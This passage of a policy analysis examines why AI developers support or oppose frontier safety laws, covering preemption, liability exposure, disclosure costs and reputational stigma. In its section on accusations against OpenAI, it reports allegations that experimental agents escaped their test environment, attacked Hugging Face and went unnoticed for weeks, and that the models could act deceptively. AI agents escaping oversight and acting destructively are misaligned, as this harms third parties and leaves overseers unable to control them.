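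Some industry estimates are far larger. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, and the group counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. The heavier duties in the frontier laws apply only to a handful of companies.

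The argument about China is a reason to keep rules light at every level of government, not to prefer federal ones. Lehane wrote in the 2025 letter that Chinese companies are unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit from the burden on their competitors, but a federal law would give them the same advantage. The argument also assumes that a few months of extra speed produce a lasting lead. Abiri disputes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) because AI capabilities spread so quickly. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems, for example, shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

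### Preemption as a way to stop the sequence

Someone who would accept law A but fears it will lead to law B may oppose both, so that a compromise acceptable to everyone never passes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. A reliable guarantee against B can solve the problem. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* notes that constitutions sometimes provide one, since people can accept a mild restriction more calmly if a court would strike down a severe one.

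Preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower ones from making or enforcing their own rules, can give AI developers a similar guarantee. If a federal law sets a ceiling, the chance of a stricter state law falls to almost zero while the ceiling lasts. If it sets only a floor, states can still add duties, so the sequence continues.

Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, said in 1995 that the industry could never win against local campaigners, and that it therefore made preemption, the use of state law to override local rules, its first priority. Within months of Princeton's smoking ban, a judge struck it down because state law already governed the subject. But in 2006 New Jersey itself banned smoking in most indoor public places.

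In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, without federal rules to replace state laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. By mid-June 2026, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

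The 2026 drafts offered more in exchange for preemption.

| Proposal | Duties for developers | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day | No state laws on AI development for three years | The sponsors reworked its frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act |
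| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks, outside audits, incident reports to a new federal official | No "new substantive obligations" on those subjects | Awaiting a rewrite that would let stronger state laws survive |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care, and the government could block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled in September without a published text |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led both House proposals. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized" in a document that did not explain how this differed from preempting them. The draft would also have overridden AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI was fighting in court. Trahan's office (2026) argued that AB 2013 burdens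 start-ups and open-source developers as well as large companies. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state, called the plan a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

The FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban, and on 19 November Trahan announced that the next version would set only a floor. That version would be a bad deal for a developer that wants federal law mainly to prevent stricter state laws, because the developer would face audits and incident reporting nationwide while California and New York could still impose stricter rules.

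The Senate draft would have stopped the states from setting their own rules, but it would have demanded more of developers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the federal government could have blocked a release, and that developers could have challenged the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might have gained the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

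Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, and any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the House. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want tougher rules but notes that a bill would need to survive a presidential veto. Industry groups have spent heavily to seek preemption, but the latest House plan includes less of it than the June draft did.

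### The case for a single national standard

People who want strong AI regulation can also prefer a federal law to state laws. An AI-assisted pandemic that began in Illinois would spread to other states. Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge that state officials don't have, and it would be wasteful, and possibly dangerous, for 50 states to acquire it. During an emergency, a developer's staff should be free to contain the problem without having to work out which states require a report within 72 hours and which within 15 days. There is also a democratic objection to state rules, because a law passed in Sacramento can govern a product that people across the country use, and most of them can't vote in California.

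Some organisations that work on AI safety accept much of this. The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI. It opposed passing the draft as written, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The main difficulty is that a federal ceiling could end state duties on the day it takes effect, while a new federal office might need a year or more to hire staff and write standards. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the FRONTIER Act, therefore asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready. A developer that mainly wants one set of rules would lose little by agreeing to this, but the delay would matter much more to one that wants to stop states from adding new duties.

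## How can a duty to plan or disclose raise a firm's exposure in court?

Even a single national law would leave developers open to lawsuits, and a law that requires only documents can make those lawsuits easier for plaintiffs to win. For example, gaps in a restaurant's refrigerator log can help a sick customer win a lawsuit because they show that the restaurant broke a rule meant to prevent that kind of illness.

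A firm's legal exposure is the expected cost of penalties, lawsuits and damages. The amount a duty to plan or disclose adds to that exposure depends on what an injured person has to prove.

### From a safety plan to a lost lawsuit

In most American lawsuits over accidents, the injured person has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury. It is hard to say what a reasonable company does with a new technology, but a statute can provide a standard. If a law requires every developer to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, a jury is unlikely to believe that a reasonable developer would skip the test.

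Breaking a safety law can also count as negligence in itself (negligence per se) if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the victim. In California, the breach creates a presumption of negligence, which the company can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. New York's courts treat the breach of a specific duty in a state statute as negligence, but treat the breach of an agency's rule only as evidence of negligence. The victim still has to prove that the breach caused the harm. That would be hard if a developer had published its safety framework a week late, because the delay is unlikely to have helped anyone build a weapon.

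A company that publishes a plan and then departs from it can be accused of deceiving its customers, which consumer protection law forbids. Officials have long used that law against companies that break their own privacy policies. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post such a policy. A lawyer can write one in an afternoon, but the company then has to keep to it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of violating a 2012 settlement over broken privacy promises. The case shows how much a broken promise can cost, but because Facebook had made many of those promises voluntarily, it doesn't show how much a duty to publish adds to a company's legal exposure.

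Risk assessments can also become evidence of what a company knew. California juries can award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation, if a company consciously disregarded people's safety. In 1978 a jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages after a Pinto caught fire in a crash and badly burned a 13-year-old boy. The evidence included Ford's own crash tests, which had shown that the fuel tank was weak. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi described similar cases to people eligible for jury service. He found that a careful analysis of risks and costs did not protect a company from punitive damages and could increase them.

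A disclosure law therefore hurts a company that would rather keep fewer records. But frontier developers already test their models, and a victim's lawyer can demand the results during a lawsuit whether or not a law required the tests. The law adds evidence mainly where a developer would otherwise have skipped an assessment or not recorded it.

### The cost of a weaker defence

Suppose an AI developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. If that happened today, there would be a 20% chance that a court would hold the developer liable. A new law requires it to write risk assessments, which raises that chance to 30%. The law adds expected damages of

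0.005 × (0.30 − 0.20) × $20 billion = $10 million a year

Over ten years this comes to $100 million, nearly 60 times the highest estimate of the RAISE Act's paperwork costs. Even a rise from 20% to 22% would add $20 million, enough to justify the hypothetical lobbying campaign described earlier. These numbers are all invented, and a real developer would have little basis for choosing its own.

The calculation also assumes that the law doesn't improve safety. If the assessments led the developer to fix some problems, and the yearly chance of disaster fell from 0.5% to 0.3%, its expected damages would fall from $20 million a year to $18 million, even though courts would be more likely to hold it liable for a disaster. In this example, the law saves the developer money if it prevents more than a third of disasters.

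A developer that already assesses its risks carefully gets little of this benefit, because the law hardly changes what it does. But victims still gain a new kind of breach to look for. A law that costs little to follow and changes almost nothing in practice could therefore raise a careful developer's exposure more than a demanding law that prevents accidents.

### Lawsuits, rules and limited assets

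In a 1984 article on liability and regulation, Shavell examines when society should rely on the threat of lawsuits to make companies careful and when it should use safety rules. Companies usually know more than officials about their own risks, which favours lawsuits. Lawsuits are also cheaper to run, because courts get involved only after something goes wrong, while inspectors have to check everyone. But lawsuits deter too little when the harm exceeds a company's assets or is so hard to trace that the company might never face a successful suit.

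Suppose that $30 million a year of extra safety work would halve the developer's annual chance of disaster, from 0.5% to 0.25%. The work would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth doing. A developer that could pay the full $20 billion in damages, and was certain that a court would make it pay, would save $50 million a year in expected damages, so it would do the work. A developer with only $2 billion would save $5 million, so it wouldn't. Even the richer developer would save only $10 million if it had a 20% chance of being held liable, so it wouldn't do the work either. In both cases, a rule that requires the work can help where the threat of lawsuits is too weak. Shavell concluded that society often needs both regulation and liability.

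A developer can't lose more than it has, and this limit affects lobbying too. For the developer with $2 billion, a rise from 20% to 30% in the chance of liability adds only $1 million a year to expected damages. If fear of damages after a catastrophe drove opposition to these bills, the richest companies should have objected most. Smaller developers would have more reason to worry about fines and legal fees, which they could face without a catastrophe.

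A rich company could try to benefit from the same limit by putting a dangerous model in a subsidiary that owns very little. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version the governor vetoed, would have required courts to disregard such an arrangement if a developer had purposely and unreasonably used it to avoid liability. The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted the developer's liability under the bill to its customers.

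### How the bills treated liability

SB 1047 would have helped victims at nearly every stage of a lawsuit. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Developers had to write safety protocols detailed enough for an outsider to check whether they were followed, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. They also had to take reasonable care to ensure that a model's actions could be traced back to it, which would have made it easier to prove what caused a disaster.

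A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement to the attorney general about the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the safety protocol wouldn't prevent them. After a disaster, that statement could be powerful evidence that the company had known of the danger.

Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for violating its safety duties. The attorney general could have sought damages, including punitive damages. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. Good documents could also have protected a developer, because a court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully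 it had followed the protocol, how both compared with other developers' efforts, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

SB 53 mainly holds large developers to their own frameworks, though it also forbids misleading statements about compliance. It imposes no general duty of reasonable care, and its penalties are small. But victims of a catastrophe can still sue for ordinary negligence, and they could show the jury that the developer violated its own framework. Courts have not yet decided whether California's presumption of negligence applies when a company breaks rules it wrote for itself. Until they do, developers have a reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments.

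Removing the ban on unreasonably risky models from the RAISE Act's 2025 draft reduced developers' exposure to enforcement by the attorney general more than their exposure to lawsuits by victims. Courts in negligence cases already consider whether a company took an unreasonable risk, but the ban would have let the state act before anyone was hurt.

| Bill | Main duty a court could enforce | Largest penalty for a first violation, if the model's training computation cost $1 billion |
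|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | $100 million, plus damages |
| RAISE Act, 2025 draft | Don't release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, final | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework, follow it and hire an auditor | $1 million |

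### Did SB 1047 create new civil liability?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, was one of SB 1047's most prominent opponents. On 1 July 2024, the bill's sponsor, Senator Wiener, accused it and the start-up investor Y Combinator of spreading falsehoods, in a letter headed *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He had argued that the bill created no new liability for start-ups, partly because developers were already liable under existing law. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that this existing liability was limited. Most people use software under a contract, it said, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when a contract governs the relationship.

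That legal rule is real, but it has little to do with most of the harms SB 1047 covers. If a terrorist poisons someone with a weapon designed by AI, the victim probably has no contract with the developer, and the injury isn't purely financial. California's civil code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill.

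Andreessen Horowitz's argument is stronger for financial losses. In 2019 California's supreme court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak couldn't sue the gas company in negligence for lost income alone. A shop that lost sales because an AI-assisted cyberattack cut off its electricity might be unable to sue the AI's developer in negligence for the same reason. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, so it might have made developers pay for some losses that they otherwise wouldn't have had to.

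The firm was also right that the bill gave the attorney general new powers. Ordinary negligence law doesn't let a state fine a developer a tenth of the cost of its training computation, or fine it at all when nobody has been hurt. The letter's claim that SB 1047 created new civil liability is therefore true, but a founder could misread it to mean that, without the bill, nobody could sue a developer over a catastrophe.

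The letter addressed an earlier version of the bill, and some of its other complaints were out of date within a month. For instance, the firm objected that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through a public records request, but the final text exempted the safety protocol and the audit report from such requests. The firm also warned that officers who misjudged a risk in a sworn statement could be criminally liable. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, replied that only people who intentionally lied to the government would have been liable, and lawmakers removed the threat of perjury anyway. Brookings (2024) attributed part of the wider dispute to possible misrepresentations of the bill's text, and found that these misrepresentations had influenced the final amendments.

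Two of the firm's points apply to any disclosure law. Courts often treat official guidelines as a sign of what is reasonable, so even voluntary guidance can affect a lawsuit. Lawyers will also advise a company to list every conceivable risk, so that nobody can later accuse it of hiding one. This makes the disclosure less useful, because readers can't tell which risks the company takes seriously.

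### Accusations against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, for models with a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had rated the model high-risk but didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model.

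In September, the group made a second accusation, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but hadn't done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither accusation had led to a publicly known penalty by early December. If a court found one violation in each accusation, OpenAI would owe at most $2 million. Nobody could have breached the RAISE Act in 2026, because it takes effect in January 2027.

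A much more serious case began in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). SB 53 didn't cover the attack (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). SB 1047 might have, because it would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

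California sued OpenAI in November anyway. On its title page, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but according to the complaint, it had for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also argues that OpenAI knew the models could behave destructively and deceptively. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) summarises part of the case as an accusation that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims.

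No court has tested these allegations yet, but they show how a prosecutor can use a developer's safety assurances as promises and its knowledge of a danger as proof of fault. Florida, which has no law like SB 53, had already sued OpenAI in June under its consumer protection statute and common law. The state also wants the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

Both lawsuits make legal exposure a weaker reason to fight a disclosure law. If states can already sue developers over what the developers knew and told the public, the law may raise the chance of a successful suit by much less than the ten percentage points in the example. It probably matters more to a developer that would otherwise have published nothing about safety, because without the law prosecutors would have fewer of the developer's statements to quote.

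### When following a rule protects a firm

A rule can also reduce a firm's exposure in court. In 1992 the US Supreme Court decided that the federal cigarette-labelling law of 1969 blocked claims that later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings. Printing the label cost tobacco companies almost nothing, and the law spared them some potentially huge claims. Smokers could still sue over fraud or over promises a company had made.

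Following the rules protects a firm from lawsuits more under some statutes than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device before sale blocks many lawsuits over its safety, but a year later it let a patient sue a drug maker over a label that federal officials had approved. Where no law blocks the lawsuit, a company that followed the rules can offer that as evidence of care, but a jury may still find it negligent. In the earlier example, the developer would save $5 million a year if such evidence lowered its chance of being liable from 20% to 15%.

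In February 2026 Illinois senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill that would have given AI developers much stronger protection. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and hadn't caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. A victim could no longer win against such a developer by proving only carelessness. If this lowered the chance of liability from 20% to 2%, the developer would save $18 million a year, many times the cost of writing the documents. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. OpenAI had already signed the European code of practice, so it might have qualified with almost no extra work.

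Shavell explained the danger of such an exchange in 1984. If following a rule fully protects companies from liability, they have no reason to do more than it requires, even when they know of a risk that regulators missed. He also thought that breaking a rule shouldn't automatically prove negligence, because some rules require unusually safe companies to take pointless precautions. His warning about liability protection applies particularly well to SB 3444, which would have required developers to publish a plan but protected them from ordinary negligence claims even if the plan was poor.

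OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). In May, after a public outcry, the company told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said that the company had backed the bill to help bring state rules into line with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbor for support. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the testimony from an article in Transformer, which described OpenAI as backtracking.

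Niedermeyer's explanation is consistent with OpenAI's earlier requests for matching rules, and SB 3444 let developers rely on European or federal commitments. But the shield was the bill's central provision, so a company that testified for the bill without mentioning the shield could hardly expect people to think it opposed that provision.

OpenAI then joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, whose yearly audits will produce more documents that someone could use against a developer in court. A company that cared mostly about lawsuits probably wouldn't have done this. But OpenAI may have lost little by giving up the shield in SB 3444, which experts had told Fortune (2026) in April was unlikely to pass.

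## Can a rule damage a product's reputation?

A firm that has to publish facts about its product may lose customers as well as lawsuits. If a city makes restaurants post their hygiene grades, dirty restaurants will lose diners and clean ones may gain some. If the city instead makes every restaurant hang a sign by the door warning of deadly food poisoning, some people will eat at home, and clean restaurants will lose business too.

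Diners can learn how clean a particular restaurant's kitchen is from its hygiene grade. If the city requires the same warning sign in every restaurant, diners can't use it to compare kitchens, but they may infer that eating out is dangerous, or the city wouldn't have required it. Disclosing facts hurts only firms whose records are worse than people had assumed. An official signal of danger can also hurt a firm with nothing bad to disclose, which could explain why a careful company would oppose a rule that costs little to follow.

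### What customers infer from a law

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI product is dangerous. The customer also thinks legislators would pass a safety law with a probability of 60% if the product were dangerous and 20% if it were safe. Once the law passes, the customer should put the chance of danger at

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

If the customer thinks legislators would have passed a popular law either way, the 60% and 20% become equal and the estimate stays at 10%. The law may also reassure people. If the customer expects the law's precautions to remove half of the danger, the estimate after it passes is 12.5%, slightly above the original 10%.

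Even a tiny loss of customers would justify lobbying. If a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue lost 0.1% of its sales, it would lose $10 million in revenue a year. If half of that would have been profit, the loss would be $5 million a year, or $50 million over ten years, compared with $1 million for the hypothetical campaign.

### Toxic releases and share prices

Since 1987, many American factories have had to report the toxic substances they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied the response to the first figures, published in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about firms that reported more pollution. The reporting firms' shares also did worse than market movements would explain, and the average firm lost $4.1 million in value on the day the figures came out.

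A loss of $4.1 million is modest. In the earlier example, lowering the rule's chances by five percentage points to avoid that loss would be worth about $205,000, much less than the campaign cost. The average also hides large differences between firms. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001) notes that some firms gained value when the figures appeared, which suggests that investors were learning about individual firms rather than taking the inventory as a bad sign for all of them. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the firms whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

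The losses may not be real. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) pointed out that every firm's figures came out on the same day. If oil prices dropped that day, the shares of 20 oil companies would fall together, and a researcher who counted them as 20 separate pieces of evidence would be far too confident. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on the shares of petroleum companies. That leaves open whether chemical companies lost value. In *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century*, Massier and Römer (2012) did find that listed German firms lost value when a European pollution register appeared.

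A fall in share price also needn't mean that a firm's reputation has suffered. Investors may expect fines, clean-up bills or lost government contracts. Cohen cites several studies of other bad environmental news, such as oil spills, which found that these expected losses explained the whole fall, though he considers the matter unsettled. Bui concluded that disclosure most probably made refineries cleaner because state and local governments used the data to write stricter rules. If so, the firms had more reason to fear the precedent effect than a bad reaction from customers.

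### The fight over food labels

When several American states considered mandatory labels for genetically engineered ingredients, food companies worried more about what shoppers would infer from a label than about the fact it disclosed. The scientific consensus is that these foods are safe to eat, but *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling* (Thomas, Fan and Stevens, 2020) cites a 2018 survey in which 49% of Americans thought them worse for health than other foods. Monsanto, which sold engineered seeds, wrote in *Food & Nutrition* that people might take a label as a warning. According to AAHA's *Controversial food-labeling proposition defeated in California* (2012), companies that opposed Proposition 37, the labeling measure, said it would leave their foods "stigmatized". The American Association for the Advancement of Science, quoted in Scientific American's *Prop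 37 Loses, Scientists Cheer*, also predicted that a mandatory label would "mislead and falsely alarm consumers".

Opponents raised $45.9 million to fight Proposition 37, which lost in November 2012, according to WGBH (2012). The next year they spent $22 million, a state record, to defeat a similar measure in Washington, The Columbian reported. Voters rejected both by less than three percentage points.

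Those sums are far larger than the cost of printing a few extra words, but labelling involves other work. GMO Pundit's *The Billion dollar question* (2014) reproduces a Nature Biotechnology editorial which argued that farmers, shippers and processors would have to keep engineered and ordinary crops separate all the way to the consumer. Consumer Reports' *GMO labeling will cost consumers less than a penny a day* (2014) says that a review for Consumers Union, which supported labelling, put the median cost at $2.30 per person a year. Food Safety News (2014) gives the range of estimates as $0.32 to $15.01 and notes that the review assumed companies wouldn't change their ingredients.

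At $2.30 per person, the annual cost for California's 38 million people would be about $87 million. If the companies had expected to pay all of that for ten years, lowering the measure's chance of passing by about five percentage points would have justified the $45.9 million campaign. They could probably have passed much of the cost on to shoppers, so the campaign would have needed a larger effect. Still, direct costs could account for a good part of the spending, so the size of the campaigns is weak evidence that the companies feared stigma.

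The companies also worried about what customers would think of the campaign itself. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Campaign finance penalty believed to be largest in U.S. history* describes how the Grocery Manufacturers Association collected its members' money in a "Defense of Brands" account and concealed who had paid. One of its executives said the account would shield companies from "public disclosure and possible criticism". The association paid $9 million to settle the state's lawsuit. The criticism the companies feared is part of k, the cost of opposing a rule, in the inequality from the start.

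### What happened when Vermont required labels

Vermont's 2014 labelling law took effect on 1 July 2016, and a federal law overrode it four weeks later. Researchers who have used this episode to test the companies' prediction disagree about the result.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared surveys of 7,871 people in Vermont and the rest of the country, and reported that labelling reduced opposition to engineered food by 19%. That figure comes from a model that allows for separate trends in the two places, and opposition in Vermont had been rising. Their simplest comparison gives a fall of 0.28 on a five-point scale. The averages from each survey are weaker evidence that labels reduced opposition than either figure.

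| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016, after labels | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017, after labels | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

The gap shrank sharply after the labels appeared, but by March 2017 it had almost returned to its level of three years earlier. Much of the apparent improvement depends on an unusually high reading just before the law took effect and an unusually low one just after. The survey questions also differed, with Vermonters asked about their support for engineered food and people elsewhere about their health worries. The results are weak evidence that labels reassure people, but they include no evidence that labels frightened anyone.

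What people say in surveys may not match what they buy. Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure*, used breakfast cereal sales from thousands of grocery stores and found no measurable change in demand when Vermont made GMO labels mandatory. Earlier surveys and laboratory experiments had suggested that people would pay over 40% more on average to avoid engineered ingredients. The economists argue that shoppers who cared were already buying products with a voluntary "non-GMO" label. Several large brands had also added the new labels nationwide a few months before the deadline, so shoppers in other states could see them too, which weakens the comparison with Vermont.

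The political fight, however, did change what people bought. Adalja and colleagues used Google searches to measure local interest in the subject, which rose during labelling campaigns whether or not the measure passed. They estimated that 17 new non-GMO cereals launched during these peaks would have had a 29% smaller market share without the extra attention. A company that spends millions on advertisements against a label may therefore make shoppers worry about the ingredient, and then lose sales even if it wins the vote.

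Soup makers had more reason to worry. Thomas and colleagues found that sales of Campbell's labelled soups fell in Vermont during July 2016, while sales of organic and non-GMO products rose. Soup sales recovered only partly after the law ended. The fall was 5.9% in the published version of the research, according to Seed World's *Mandatory Labeling Could Impact Sales of GE Products* (2022). Fan, quoted by Penn State, called the decrease small.

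A 5.9% drop in sales might matter to a soup company. If a brand with $1 billion in yearly sales had that drop nationwide, and 30 cents of each lost dollar would have been profit, it would lose about $18 million in profit a year. However, the 5.9% estimate comes from one brand and mainly from one month. Campbell's had also been the first big American food company to announce that it would label its products, so its customers may have been unusually aware of the change.

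The federal labels became compulsory in January 2022. They use the less familiar word "bioengineered", apply only above 5% engineered content instead of Vermont's 0.9%, and can be a QR code that shoppers must scan. Bio.News' *Consumer habits unaffected by foods labeled for bioengineered ingredients* reported more than a year later that shoppers' behaviour had hardly changed. Bio.News covers the biotechnology industry, so it isn't neutral, but the result is plausible for a label that few people notice.

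### Do AI laws make AI look dangerous?

The state AI laws use much more alarming language than a food label. They define catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. This definition excludes lesser dangers and doesn't classify any existing model as dangerous, but someone who sees only a headline about a "catastrophic risk" law may not know that.

Incident reports could have a similar effect. California exempts these reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymous yearly summaries. This protects a developer that has had an accident, but it may hurt the reputation of one that hasn't. If a summary lists six incidents and the law covers only a handful of companies, customers may suspect all of them.

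Several critics of SB 1047 objected to its focus on catastrophe without arguing that it would scare customers. CalChamber, California's main business lobby, collected some of their statements in August 2024. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, wrote that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. A group of university researchers called AI risk forecasting "unscientific". CalChamber's own complaints were about vague standards, liability and the shutdown requirement.

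The debate over SB 53 was similar. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that AI companies opposed the bill as the first step down a slippery slope. It also quotes an analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm".

Food companies said openly that labels would stigmatise their products, even though a company might keep quiet about stigma to avoid drawing attention to its product's possible dangers. It would also be odd for a developer that mainly feared alarming the public to join a loud argument about whether AI could cause mass deaths, since the argument may do more harm than the law, as it did with cereal.

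The evidence that AI developers oppose laws because of reputation is weaker than the evidence that they oppose them because of lost discretion, precedent or legal exposure. Anthropic and OpenAI have objected in writing over control and later state rules, and California has already used OpenAI's safety assurances against it in a lawsuit. The evidence for reputational harm rests mostly on comparisons with other industries, where the effects were small or disputed.

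Share prices are unlikely to show whether SB 53 damaged AI developers' reputations. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Newsom signed the law. Google's parent company and Microsoft were publicly traded, but they earn most of their money from other products, and their shares often move by 1% in a day for unrelated reasons. If the law had cut the value of a $3 trillion company by 0.1%, shareholders would have lost $3 billion, but nobody could have distinguished that loss from ordinary price movements. A lack of visible damage therefore doesn't prove that the companies had nothing to fear.

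A better reason to doubt that the laws add much stigma is that developers already warn the public about AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who took that seriously would learn little about the danger from a state law on safety documents. Developers also publicly rate their own models' risks, as OpenAI did when it classified a coding model as a high cybersecurity risk.

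Customers may discount AI developers' warnings about catastrophe as marketing, or assume they are about future systems, but take a law more seriously because legislators have no product to sell. Companies that have never given such warnings would lose more from a law that associates AI with catastrophe. Start-ups might also lose more, since they would still face public fear of AI even if a revenue threshold exempted them from the paperwork.

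A law can also make a product easier to trust, because customers can't inspect a frontier model and have little reason to believe a company that merely says it is careful. According to Albergotti, Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would formalise what leading developers already did. A hospital choosing an AI system might be reassured to learn that its developer must follow a published safety framework and faces a fine for lying about it. But if every large developer must do the same, the hospital has no new reason to prefer one over another.

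## Who opposes frontier AI safety bills, and whose interests do they represent?

The losses described so far fall mainly on developers, but most opponents of SB 1047 had never trained a frontier model. More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. They included trade associations, venture capital firms, members of Congress and the mayor of San Francisco. A state Senate analysis listed more than three times as many opponents as supporters.

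Californians, however, favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covered the bill from its supporters' side. A tally of registered positions leaves out everyone who did not register one, so it mostly measures how well each side has organised.

### How the positions divided

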